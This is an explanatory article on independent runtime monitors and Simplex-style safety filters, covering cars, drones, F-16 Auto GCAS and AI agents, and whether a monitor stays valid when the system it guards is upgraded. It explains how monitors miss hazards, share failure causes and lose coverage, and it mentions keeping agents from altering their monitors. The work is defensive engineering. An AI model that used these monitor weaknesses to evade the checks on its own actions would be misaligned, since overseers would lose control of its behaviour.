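# Independent runtime monitors for AI systems: can one safeguard outlast upgrades of the AI it guards?

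## What a separate runtime monitor is and what is claimed for it

A runtime monitor is a safeguard that engineers build separately from an AI system to check what the system does while it is running. When a check fails, the monitor blocks the action, replaces it with a safer one, pauses the system or alerts a person. Control engineers have worked on this idea for decades, mostly for machines that move, under names such as run time assurance, safety filter, shield and sandbox. Such monitors now also check chatbots and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own by using software tools).

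Building a second system to watch the first costs money and adds parts that can break. One reason to do it anyway is that developers often replace AI systems, and a safeguard that could stay in place each time would save a lot of repeated work.

### The parts

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on this kind of design, uses the example of a car heading straight for a wall. The *guarded system* is whoever or whatever drives the car. The *specification*, the written statement of what the monitor must prevent, is that the car must not touch the wall.

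A monitor that tested only for contact would act too late. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet broken the rule, but it can no longer stop in time. So the monitor needs a *fallback*, a simple behaviour that takes over from the driver (here, full braking), and it has to check whether the fallback would still work. If the brakes can slow the car at a rate *a* and the wall is at a distance *d*, the car can stop in time as long as its speed *v* satisfies *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. The states that pass this test make up the *safe set*. The monitor repeats the test many times a second, and when the driver is about to take the car out of the safe set, it makes an *intervention*, cutting off the driver's command and braking.

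A monitor for a software agent checks the agent when it makes a tool call, such as a request to delete a file. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that holds each call before it runs, works out what state the call would leave the environment in, and tests that state against a policy that either allows or blocks the call. The fallback is more limited than braking, and is often just a refusal.

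Someone has to write the specification, and that can be the hardest part. Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, treats monitoring as a technical check against expectations that people supply from outside. In her example of a bank's AI that decides on loans, a monitor can flag unfair decisions only after somebody has defined "fair", and the training data may not contain a definition. Engineers must then build the component that checks the system against the specification, and add observation points to the system. According to *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), good observation points disturb the system's behaviour and speed as little as possible.

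Monitors make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a harmful action that the monitor lets through, and a *false alarm* is a harmless action that it stops or flags. Making a monitor more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, and the right balance depends on the consequences of each error. Hobbs and colleagues compare lifts with fighter aircraft. Lift doors that fail to detect a person can injure someone, while doors that reopen for no reason only cause a short wait, so designers accept false alarms. In a fighter, an unneeded takeover interrupts the mission, so the tolerance for false alarms is very low.

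The main alternative to a separate monitor is to train safety into the guarded system itself, through methods such as improving the training data or making the model more robust to unfamiliar inputs. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in their survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, grant that such methods make AI systems safer but point out that they give no strict guarantee, nor even a probabilistic one. The training data may lack rare cases that arise in operation, and testing can reveal failures without showing that none remain.

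Trained-in safety also differs from a separate monitor in a practical way. It is stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned, so an *upgrade* (any change to the guarded system's model, training or code) can disturb it, and developers have to train and test for safety again with each version. These tests miss some faults. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a study of upgrades to the software components of embodied agents such as robots, a screening procedure examined 42 candidate upgrades before activation. It accepted all 18 harmless ones and caught 18 of the 24 faulty ones, whose faults included widened permissions and worse behaviour than before. The six it missed are a fair reason to add another safeguard as well as screening, not in place of it, since Hobbs and colleagues say that a monitor does not replace having some confidence in the guarded system.

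### Reuse, scope and simplicity

Supporters of separate monitors claim three benefits for them, and each claim is definite enough to be wrong.

A separate monitor can be reused when the system it guards is upgraded, because its validity does not depend on how that system works inside. Hobbs and colleagues make the strong claim that engineers need not verify the safeguard again when they change the controller. One of their examples is the Robotarium, a laboratory where people anywhere can submit code to drive a group of small wheeled robots. The operators could not verify every submitted program, so a filter treats each one as a black box and adjusts any command that would make two robots collide. The filter stays the same for each new user's program, which is in effect an upgrade to the controller.

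The strong version of the claim rests on a proof that covers any command the guarded system might give. The Simplex design for control software makes such a proof possible. To test the claim on a particular monitor, one would replace the guarded system, leave the monitor unchanged, and count the misses before and after. Only the guarded system can change in this test. If a car gets weaker brakes, *a* gets smaller in *v*² ≤ 2*ad*, so the old safe set is wrong even if the driver is the same. New tools or sensors for a software agent can have the same effect.

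A monitor's specification can cover the whole environment where the AI works, including side effects that never came up in training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes how a training objective that is an easily evaluated stand-in for the real one can omit side effects that a fuller objective would penalise. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds that the environment in which developers test an agent usually differs noticeably from the one where it is deployed. Onnes gives the example of an AI that recommends treatments after training on data from several hospitals. A monitor at one hospital can check the recommendations against that hospital's own protocols without anyone retraining the model.

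This claim is about what people can write down, but they can forget things as easily as a training objective can omit them. The wall monitor, for example, does not protect pedestrians. Könighofer and colleagues add that when nobody fully knows how the environment behaves, nobody knows exactly which actions are unsafe. A fair test would list the harms that actually occur where the system is used and count how many the specification covers, especially those that were absent from training.

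**Simplicity.** Checking a limit is easier than finding the best action, so the monitor can be much simpler than the AI and people can examine it more thoroughly. For example, suppose a planner looks for the shortest round trip for an electric delivery van that must visit twenty stops, including the depot where it starts and ends, and the specification limits the length of any single leg. The van can visit the other nineteen stops in 19! orders, and each loop has the same length in both directions, so there are 19!/2 different trips, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. A good planner does not try every trip, but it still does vastly more work than the monitor, which only compares each of the twenty legs with the limit. The monitor's check stays the same if the company later buys a better planner.

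This works only because the harm can be written as a simple test, such as "no leg longer than 80 kilometres". A monitor enforcing "do not send the van anywhere it will cause trouble" would need much of the information the planner has about the city, and perhaps some that the planner lacks. The check also doesn't supply a replacement when it rejects a route, so the monitor needs a fallback, such as a stock of trips that somebody has already approved.

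Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, calls the general point *solve-verify asymmetry*. For example, a rule that blocks access to the public internet works without any understanding of the agent's plans. Lu adds the same condition, that the asymmetry does not hold for every safety property. Hobbs and colleagues similarly expect the safeguard to be simple because whoever verifies it can ignore the performance goals that complicate the main controller.

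*Tether* (2026), a monitor that enforces written security rules on coding agents, shows how much the condition matters. It infers what the agent is doing from the computer's low-level operations and checks the result against rules verified in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. On two sets of test tasks it caught every violation, with false alarms in 2.3 to 5.0 per cent of cases. But those figures apply only to runs in which *Tether* can model all the agent's actions.

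The monitor may be simple, but the AI plus a monitor is more complicated than the AI alone, with more components that can fail and more places to attack. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against a monitor where a simple controller could do the job or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively.

### No new training, but new tests

The reuse claim is ambiguous, because it could mean that a monitor needs no retraining after an upgrade or that it also needs no re-validation. Retraining changes the monitor, while re-validation measures again how well it works. A monitor that needs no retraining may still need re-validation, because its miss rate can change after the upgrade even if the monitor stays the same.

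The clearest account of why comes from Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They define a monitor's *coverage* as the share of would-be crashes that it prevents. It is tempting to measure the coverage once and then, for each new version of the driver, to calculate

accident rate = rate of hazardous situations × (1 − coverage).

That would save a lot of testing, but the paper calls the saving illusory. The monitor's coverage depends on which hazards the driver gets into, and an upgrade changes the mix of hazards.

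In an invented example, an early driver gets into 100 hazardous situations per million kilometres. The monitor brakes in time in 95 of them but not in the other 5, which might involve a kind of obstacle its sensor detects poorly. Coverage is 95 per cent, and there are 5 crashes. After more training, the driver gets into only 20 hazardous situations over the same distance, but 8 are of the kind the monitor misses. Coverage drops to 60 per cent, and there are 8 crashes, where an engineer using the old coverage figure would have predicted 1. The vehicle as a whole has become more dangerous, even though the driver on its own is five times safer and the monitor has not changed.

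Terrosi and colleagues used a driving simulator to test whether further training of a neural-network driver could lower the coverage of its safety monitor. They saved the driver at several stages of training, let each version drive until it crashed, and recorded the runs. Then they replayed the recordings with a separate monitor that could apply emergency braking in the last two seconds before the crash. They found that further training could lower the monitor's coverage, and that a step of training could even make the vehicle, with driver and monitor together, less safe although the driver itself had become safer. The vehicle was primitive and its driver only partly trained, so the study shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it would happen on a road.

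The statement by Hobbs and colleagues that nobody needs to repeat the verification applies to a monitor with a proof that covers every command the driver could give. Within the assumptions of the proof, such a monitor has no misses, so a new mix of hazards changes nothing. Most monitors for AI systems do have a miss rate, and for them the mix matters. Even a proved monitor relies on a mathematical model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee lapses when the real machine departs far enough from the model. A new driver could plausibly take the car into conditions where the model is poor.

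Lu holds that the controls should be reassessed when the model, its tools or its environment changes, but that the new checks can concentrate on what is different and reuse the rest of the evidence. This is probably a sensible position, though Lu leaves it as a research problem to determine which findings carry over and under what conditions. Onnes considers monitoring especially helpful when a model keeps learning in use. That may well be true, but a measured miss rate also goes out of date fastest in that situation.

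### Kinds of independence

A monitor is of little use if it fails at the same time as the system it guards. *Independence* is the degree to which the two have separate causes of failure, and a monitor can be independent in some respects but not others.

Separate *code* means that a programming error in the AI's software does not also disable the monitor. It should also mean that the guarded system cannot alter the monitor, a point Lu stresses for AI agents, which can write and run programs. Separate *training data* matters when the monitor is a learned model, because two models trained on the same examples may be missing the same rare cases. Some monitors are deliberately designed to be less separate. An activation probe, for example, is a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal numerical states, so it depends on that model's internals.

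Terrosi and colleagues describe separate *sensors* for the monitor as good practice, and they gave theirs a LiDAR (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) that the driver did not use. Without separate sensors, one faulty instrument can mislead both driver and monitor. An intervention based on false readings may itself be dangerous. For example, an aircraft's ground-collision monitor that receives false readings of which way is up could roll the aircraft over and pull it into the ground. Lu similarly observes that several AI supervisors used at once may all rely on the same incorrect information, so their agreement does not establish that an action is safe.

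The *operator* is the organisation that runs the monitor and sets its limits. A company that runs an AI and also decides how often the monitor may interrupt it has a reason to prefer few interruptions.

### Who sets the limits, and how

Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, approaches the operator question through the problem of speed. Machine learning often works far too fast for a person to approve each decision, and slowing it to human speed defeats much of the purpose of using it. Manheim proposes that people set limits on what the system may do instead of reviewing individual decisions. He classifies these limits by how much their designers know.

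*Provable limits* require a full understanding of how the situation can develop. His example is a rule for self-driving cars that fixes a safe distance from the car ahead. Given the physics of braking, one can prove that cars never collide if they all obey the rules. *Heuristic limits* require far less understanding. Stock exchanges, for example, have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far, whatever the cause. An exchange can install one without a model of the market, but the lack of a model also makes the assurance much weaker, because trading algorithms can do damage without ever triggering the breaker.

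Manheim proposes a middle option between these, a *dynamic safety envelope*, whose limits people adjust over time. Suppose a platform uses a learning system to ban accounts that spread automated propaganda. An attacker could craft messages that teach the system to ban innocent users. If a statistical test detects a sudden change in the behaviour of the suspected bots, the system can stop, or leave the new data out of its training, until people have reviewed the change. They can take their time because they review the shift in behaviour rather than each ban. Manheim knew of no existing system of this class in 2018 and called the idea a stop-gap.

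This kind of monitor survives an upgrade in a weaker sense than the wall monitor does, because its machinery stays the same but its limits change. Each revision of the limits can introduce a new error. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) addresses this problem for specifications that an AI helps to revise. The AI may propose a new version, but a separate rule-based component decides whether to activate it, and only after statistical checks on what happens following the proposal.

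Manheim also argues that if the limits are separate from the AI, the people who set them need not be the people who operate the AI. An industry consortium or a government regulator could set them instead. He concedes that several parties would then have to agree on what safety they want and how cautious the limits should be.

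## The Simplex design: a safety proof that does not depend on the controller

Simplex is a design for control software in which a simple, well-tested controller can take over from a complicated one that nobody can fully check. Its original purpose was to make upgrades safe. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes it as a way to introduce new control software while the system is running, and demonstrates it on a process that deposits thin films in chip manufacturing.

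Lui Sha, a co-author of that paper, made the general argument in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". A common protection against software errors is to build several different versions of the same program and hope that they don't all fail together. In a set of slides on Sha's article, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo reports that dividing a development budget this way can raise or lower reliability, depending on how the parts fit together. A single simple, reliable component that can keep the critical functions going matters more. Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

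### The proof

Hobbs and colleagues give a general form of the design that covers cars, aircraft and spacecraft. At each step the controller proposes a command, u_des (for "desired"), and the monitor sends a command, u_act (for "actual"), to the machine. The monitor must keep the machine within the specification and, subject to that, keep u_act as close to u_des as possible, so the two are usually the same.

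The *constraint set* contains every state that satisfies the specification at that moment, including the state of the speeding car two feet from the wall. The safe set is a subset that excludes such states. It is *forward invariant*, which means that if the machine is in the set and the fallback has control, the machine stays in the set forever. The safe set therefore depends on the fallback.

The simplest version of the monitor uses a model *F* that predicts the machine's state one step ahead from its current state *x* and a command *u*. When the controller proposes u_des, the monitor calculates *F*(*x*, u_des). If the result is in the safe set, the monitor passes the command on unchanged. Otherwise it sends the fallback's command.

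A short induction proves that this works. Suppose the machine is in the safe set at step *i*. If the monitor accepts the command, the next state is in the safe set, because that was the condition for accepting it. If the monitor rejects the command, the fallback acts for one step, and by forward invariance the next state is also in the safe set. So a machine that starts in the safe set stays there, and since the safe set is part of the constraint set, the machine never violates the specification.

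This argument does not depend on how the controller chooses its commands, so the controller could be a skilled pilot, a neural network or a program that picks commands at random. Researchers have even put such monitors, called *shields*, around systems that are still learning by trial and error.

The proof still assumes that the machine starts in the safe set, the model predicts the next state correctly, the sensors measure the present state correctly, and the fallback works when the monitor switches to it. If any of these assumptions is false, the proof no longer applies, however good the controller is.

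### A car, a wall and a tenth of a second

Suppose the car from the earlier wall example is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s², its motor can accelerate it at 3 m/s², and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. The car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop under full braking.

The monitor has to intervene before the distance falls to 40 metres, because the car follows each accepted command for a tenth of a second until the next check. Suppose the controller proposes full acceleration. In 0.1 seconds the car would travel 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 metres and reach 20.3 m/s. It would then need 20.3²/10 = 41.209 metres to stop. The monitor can therefore accept the command only if at least 2.015 + 41.209 ≈ 43.2 metres remain.

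The monitor therefore rejects the command with 43 metres left and brakes. A tenth of a second later the car is moving at 19.5 m/s, with 41.025 metres left and 38.025 metres needed to stop. It still has 3 metres to spare, as it did before braking, which is what forward invariance means in this case. If the controller had commanded a constant speed, it could have continued until 42 metres remained, because the monitor tests the command it actually receives.

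Full braking at the last moment is safe but rough on the passengers, and sudden switching can wear out the machinery. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a gentler monitor, the *active set invariance filter*, which changes a command only as much as needed to keep the machine safe. The Robotarium's filter is of this kind. For the car, we can define *h* = 2*bd* − *v*², where *b* is the braking rate, *d* the distance to the wall and *v* the speed. *h* is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast *h* can fall, and the limit tightens as *h* approaches zero.

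One simple rule is that *h* may lose value at a rate of no more than *h* per second. If *u* is the car's acceleration, *h* changes at the rate −2*v*(*b* + *u*), so the rule becomes

*u* ≤ −*b* + *h*/(2*v*).

At 20 m/s with 80 metres left, this limit is 5 m/s², which is more than the motor can deliver, so the filter does not restrict the controller. With 60 metres left, the limit is zero, and the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. With 50 metres left, the car has to brake at half strength, and with 40 metres left, it has to brake fully. The filter starts to restrict full acceleration at 72 metres, much earlier than the switching monitor does. A rule that let *h* fall faster would intervene later and make the car brake harder.

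Hobbs and colleagues tested a switching monitor and a filter in simulation with about the worst controller possible, one that commanded full acceleration towards the obstacle at every step. Both monitors kept the vehicle in much the same region, though the filter was slightly more conservative.

### Upgrading the controller and upgrading the machine

The braking example shows why Hobbs and colleagues can claim that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change the controller. The figure of 43.2 metres depends on the car's speed, brakes and motor and the time between checks, not on the driving software, so even a much better controller would not change it.

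A stronger motor changes it. If the car can accelerate at 6 m/s², it travels 2.03 metres in the first tenth of a second and reaches 20.6 m/s, from which it needs 42.436 metres to stop. The monitor must now act when less than about 44.5 metres remain. If the engineers forgot to update it, it would still accept full acceleration at 44 metres, and a tenth of a second later the car could no longer stop in time. The same calculation gives the effect of other changes:

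| Change to the car | Distance below which the monitor must refuse full acceleration at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2 m |
| New driving software | 43.2 m |
| Motor that accelerates at 6 m/s² | 44.5 m |
| Brakes that slow the car at only 4 m/s² | 53.5 m |
| A check every 0.5 seconds | 56.6 m |

It isn't always obvious which kind of change an upgrade is. Suppose the car had the stronger motor all along, but a line in the driving software limited its acceleration to 3 m/s². An update that removes this line changes only code, but it has the same effect on the monitor as installing a new motor. An update could also slow the monitor's checks if the new driving software runs on the same processor and uses more processor time.

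Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex handles software failures well but may not work after a physical failure, because the damaged machine may no longer respond to commands as the original design assumed.

One remedy is to build the uncertainty into the model. Hobbs and colleagues add a disturbance that can take any value within a stated range, and require the machine to stay in the safe set for every one of those values. If the engineers know that the brakes will deliver between 4 and 5 m/s², they have to design the monitor for 4 and have it act at 53.5 metres. The car will then stop in time with worn brakes or on a wet road, but on a dry road with good brakes it will stop ten metres earlier than necessary. A monitor with a wide margin can also keep working after some changes to the machine, provided that they stay within the range.

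How much work a new machine causes also depends on how the monitor represents its safe set. For a simple machine like the car, engineers can write the set down as a formula. For a complicated one they may not be able to, and the monitor instead simulates the fallback from the predicted state and checks that it reaches a condition known to be safe, such as coming to rest for a ground vehicle or flying in a circle for an aeroplane. The system that keeps F-16 fighters from hitting the ground works this way. Hobbs and colleagues note that such a monitor is easier to adapt when the model changes, because engineers only have to update the simulation and don't have to work out the whole safe set again. However, a longer simulation is more sensitive to noise.

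The proof covers misses but not the number of interruptions, even when only the controller changes. A new controller that drives closer to obstacles will trigger the monitor more often, and the car could stay safe but be interrupted so often that it is nearly useless. Hobbs and colleagues suggest counting the time steps in which the fallback is in control. Engineers would need to repeat the count after each upgrade, because the old count reflects how the old controller drove.

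The fallback can also cause harm that the specification leaves out. For example, a robot physically attached to another might damage both if it suddenly moved away from an obstacle. Two monitors on the same machine can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first may avoid the ground and still cross the boundary. Each monitor's induction assumes that its own fallback command reaches the machine, and here one of the two commands doesn't. A single monitor that checks both limits can look for a manoeuvre that respects both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

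For these reasons, Hobbs and colleagues do not recommend the design where a simple or fully verified controller is enough. They also warn that a monitor may be a needless complication if a failure would endanger neither people nor the mission.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof on paper can contain mistakes, and it is easy to forget what happens between one check and the next. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, a 2024 paper from NASA, put the Simplex argument into PVS, a program in which every step of a proof has to follow from explicit rules. Their version divides the safety of the whole system into three statements, which engineers then prove for their own machine. The statements use the monitor's test, *M*, and a hand-over condition, *G*, which describes the states from which the fallback can cope:

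1. At the start, the machine satisfies the specification, and either *M* or *G* holds.
2. Whatever the controller does, the machine still satisfies the specification when the monitor next checks, and if *M* has failed by then, *G* holds.
3. From any state where *G* holds, the fallback keeps the machine within the specification for as long as it runs.

Their example is again a vehicle in front of a wall. It starts at rest, and its controller is a black box. The proof assumes only that the controller never accelerates harder than a limit *A*. The fallback brakes at the same rate *A*. If the vehicle has a distance *L* available, then at hand-over it must have used no more than half of *L* and be moving no faster than √(*AL*). For *L* = 100 metres and *A* = 5 m/s², the maximum speed is about 22.4 m/s, and full braking from that speed at the halfway point takes exactly the remaining 50 metres.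 The monitor has to act somewhat before halfway because the vehicle keeps moving between checks. Slagel and colleagues did not know how long the gap between checks could be until they were working on the proof.

The one assumption about the black box is thus a limit on what the vehicle can physically do. Whether it holds depends only on the motor, whatever driving software is used.

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a follow-up by Slagel, White and colleagues, applies the method to three kinds of drone flight, treating the AI controllers as black boxes. It also adds a rule for handing control back to the AI once the danger has passed. In the first example, one drone follows another and has to keep its distance.

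In the second, a drone meets another flying straight towards it, and the fallback moves it sideways. If the drones must stay a distance *D* apart and the fallback accelerates sideways at *A*, the move takes √(2*D*/*A*) seconds. The monitor has to allow for both drones flying at top speed during that time and during the gap between checks. With *D* = 20 metres, *A* = 2.5 m/s², a top speed of 10 m/s and a check every half second, the fallback has to start while the drones are at least 110 metres apart. The proof assumes that the other drone keeps to its line. If it swerved the same way, the two could collide despite the proof.

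The third example is an aircraft that must stay inside a circular airspace. An AI chooses the route while the aircraft is in an inner circle, which has a warning ring around it. When the monitor finds the aircraft in the ring, the fallback turns it to face the centre and then flies it straight back. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance the aircraft can cover between two checks plus the diameter of its widest turn. At a top speed of 25 m/s, with a check every half second and a turn of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) per second, the minimum width is 12.5 + 100 = 112.5 metres. Replacing the route-planning AI doesn't change this width, but an aircraft that is twice as fast and turns at the same rate needs a ring 225 metres wide.

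### Checking the fallback's plan at run time

Classic Simplex needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe in advance. That proof is easy for a car in front of a wall but may be infeasible for fifteen aircraft heading for the same point. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. The fallback can be a neural network too, and it can even be wrong, because the monitor checks each of its plans before the system relies on it.

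At each step the controller proposes one command, and the fallback adds a plan for what to do afterwards, such as steering to the side of the road and stopping. The monitor simulates the whole sequence to check that it is *permanently safe*, meaning that the machine stays within its limits even if it repeats the last command forever. If the sequence passes, the monitor stores it and carries out its first command. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the monitor discards it and carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

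The proof is another induction. The monitor starts with a permanently safe plan and replaces it only with another permanently safe plan, so it always has one to follow. A monitor that rejected everything would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the controller stays in control throughout if it never proposes a command from which recovery is impossible, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts that plan.

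Mehmood and colleagues tested the design only in simulation. In the first set of tests, robots started on a circle of radius 10 and each had to cross to the other side without coming within 1.7 units of another robot. The controller and the fallback both used an optimisation method that is not guaranteed to find the best answer, and the researchers could make its answers worse by cutting its calculations short. In one run with seven robots, at the eleventh step, the fallback produced a plan in which two paths would have crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the robots got through safely on the previous plan. With twelve robots, the monitor switched to a stored plan ten times. All twelve reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

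The second set used a detailed flight model of the F-16, with a controller that simply sent every aircraft straight across a circle. Mehmood and colleagues used neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for drones as the fallback. Engineers had mostly analysed that system for encounters between two aircraft. The networks were a compressed version of a table that takes up hundreds of gigabytes.

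With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, less than the accepted 500-foot limit for a near-collision. The monitor enforced a limit of 1,500 feet, and with it the smallest distance was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the monitor changed the routes much less because it let the aircraft come within 1,600 feet of each other, while the networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision. The monitored aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart by flying in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

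The simulated aircraft can come within six inches of a 1,500-foot limit because the monitor predicts its flight with the same model that the simulation uses to fly it. A real aircraft would meet wind and would not match the model so closely. Mehmood and colleagues examined uncertainty for the seven robots, where the monitor has to check every position that a robot might reach. The check took about 2 milliseconds or less, so it seems practical for such robots. But these tests measured the speed of the check, not how well the F-16 monitor would work with a wrong model.

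Speed is the other difficulty. On a laptop, the flight simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. A single processor simulating all fifteen would run at less than four times real time, and the monitor has to decide every two seconds. A check that doesn't finish in time isn't dangerous, because the aircraft continue on the stored plan, but it takes control away from the main controller. Mehmood and colleagues accept that the design's practicality depends on the speed of its run-time checks.

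Black-Box Simplex extends the original design by letting developers replace the fallback as well as the controller without invalidating the safety proof. The model of the machine and the check itself must still be correct. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the controller and fallback, which are both unproved, on separate hardware so that a crash in either one can't take down the monitor.

### What the aviation standard requires

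A proof helps an aircraft maker only if the authorities accept it. The usual rules for aviation software require developers to show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a presentation from the aerospace company Collins, explains that nobody can trace a part of a neural network's code back to a requirement, so developers cannot show in the normal way that the network has no unintended functions.

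ASTM F3269, a standard first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, takes another approach. Its second edition came out in 2021, and Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe the draft of that edition in *ASTM F3269*. The standard calls the guarded system the *complex function*, which the developer does not have to certify to the usual level. The parts around it do need certification: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more fallbacks, called *recovery functions*.

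The monitor, the switch and the fallback must reach the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. If steering the aircraft requires level A, the strictest, all three must meet level A. This saves work because they are simpler than the neural network, and because the developer assures them once rather than for every version of the network.

The standard also requires *coverage*. Developers describe the range in which the complex function will operate, for example its speeds, its control over the aircraft or the reach of its sensors. Every point in this range must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developers must build it or forbid the aircraft to operate there. Terrosi and colleagues used the same word for the share of crashes that a monitor prevents, as measured in tests. Under the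 standard, developers instead argue for coverage in advance, and they can be wrong about a point that nobody thought of.

The proof does not by itself settle how far developers can upgrade the complex function without a new certificate. Nagarajan and colleagues aim to let developers upgrade it after the first certification with as few changes to the certificate as possible. Cofer describes a bolder aim, in which the US Federal Aviation Administration would agree that developers can change the complex function, along with its avionics and sensors, without recertifying the vehicle if the monitors are built to the standard. Neither source reports that the agency has decided to allow this.

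The induction supports the aim for software changes, but not for every sensor change. If the monitor also reads the new sensor, it estimates the aircraft's state differently, and the proof assumes that this estimate is correct. If the new sensor lets the aircraft fly faster or in worse visibility, the aircraft will reach operating points that the original coverage argument did not include. In both cases, a regulator would have good reason to ask for a new argument, even if the monitor's code is the same.

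Cofer's presentation includes a demonstration with a learned controller. A neural network estimates the position of a runway or taxiway centre line from camera images, and the aircraft steers by this estimate. Separate monitors calculate how far the aircraft has strayed from the line. One uses satellite positioning, another finds the line in camera images with conventional methods, and a third uses measured accelerations when the other two are unavailable. The system lets the aircraft continue, slows it down or stops it, depending on how far it is likely to stray. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft has to stop on the runway less often.

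To provoke errors, Cofer's team used poorly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi it at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. This comes close to testing the reuse claim, since it pairs the same kind of monitor with a different guarded system, but the presentation shows only single runs and doesn't report how often the monitors miss errors.

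Cofer also questions whether engineers can always build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the learned component. The monitor for the car and the wall needs only a distance and a speed, and it is given both. On the taxiway, most of the problem is locating the aircraft, which is also what the network is used for. With satellite positioning, the monitor can locate the aircraft without interpreting images. When the signal is lost, the monitor also has to find the line in an image, or else calculate the aircraft's position from its accelerations, and small errors in those add up as it taxies.

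## Automatic ground collision avoidance: one safeguard on several aircraft

Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are unconscious, disoriented or distracted. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over from such a pilot at the last moment and pulls the aircraft up. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) worked on it for nearly three decades, and the US Air Force has flown it on F-16 fighters since late 2014. Engineers have since adapted it to very different aircraft, so it is a good test of how much of a monitor can be reused on a different system.

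### The last safe moment

While the pilot flies, the system keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. On the F-16, the recovery is always to roll until the wings are level and then pull up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. The system compares the predicted path with a stored digital map of the terrain, raised by a safety buffer. The pilot keeps control until the path is about to touch the buffer, at which point the system starts the recovery. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on course to clear the ground.

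A rough calculation gives an idea of how late it can wait. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees over flat ground at 200 metres per second. Treat the pull-up as part of a circle, and assume that one of the five g only carries the aircraft's weight. For a pull of *n* g at speed *v*, the radius of the circle is

*r* = *v*²/((*n* − 1)*g*) = 200²/(4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,020 metres,

and the aircraft loses *r*(1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 metres of height before it is level. It also loses 100 metres for every second it spends rolling. If the roll takes one second, the recovery has to start about 237 metres above the ground, plus the buffer.

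### The recovery of May 2016 and the record since

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9g over the Arizona desert. Hobbs and colleagues report that the turn became a dive and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Voice warnings in the cockpit alerted him to the altitude and then told him to pull up. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times for him to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

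An F-16 without the system had a similar emergency in Taiwan in December 2025. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that the pilot blacked out and the aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before repeated calls from another pilot woke him in time to land safely.

The published count of rescues has grown slowly. AFRL credited the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, the latest in July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a later total of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin gives the highest figure, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, but does not date it. All 12 aircraft are F-16s. The F-35 fighter received the system in 2019, and Asia Times reported about a year later that it had not yet saved an F-35A.

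These numbers are small, and counting each rescue requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time. There is little doubt about that when a pilot is unconscious at 8,000 feet and falling fast. AFRL's claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 ground collisions is much harder to check, because a dozen rescues are too few to establish such a precise figure.

Auto GCAS cannot help when it lacks power or data. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an F-16 that crashed in South Korea after a partial electrical failure 11 seconds into the flight. In less than 30 seconds, essential equipment began to fail, including Auto GCAS and the inertial navigation system, which tells the pilot where the horizon is. The pilot therefore lost his instruments and the safeguard at about the same time, from the same failure, when he most needed the safeguard.

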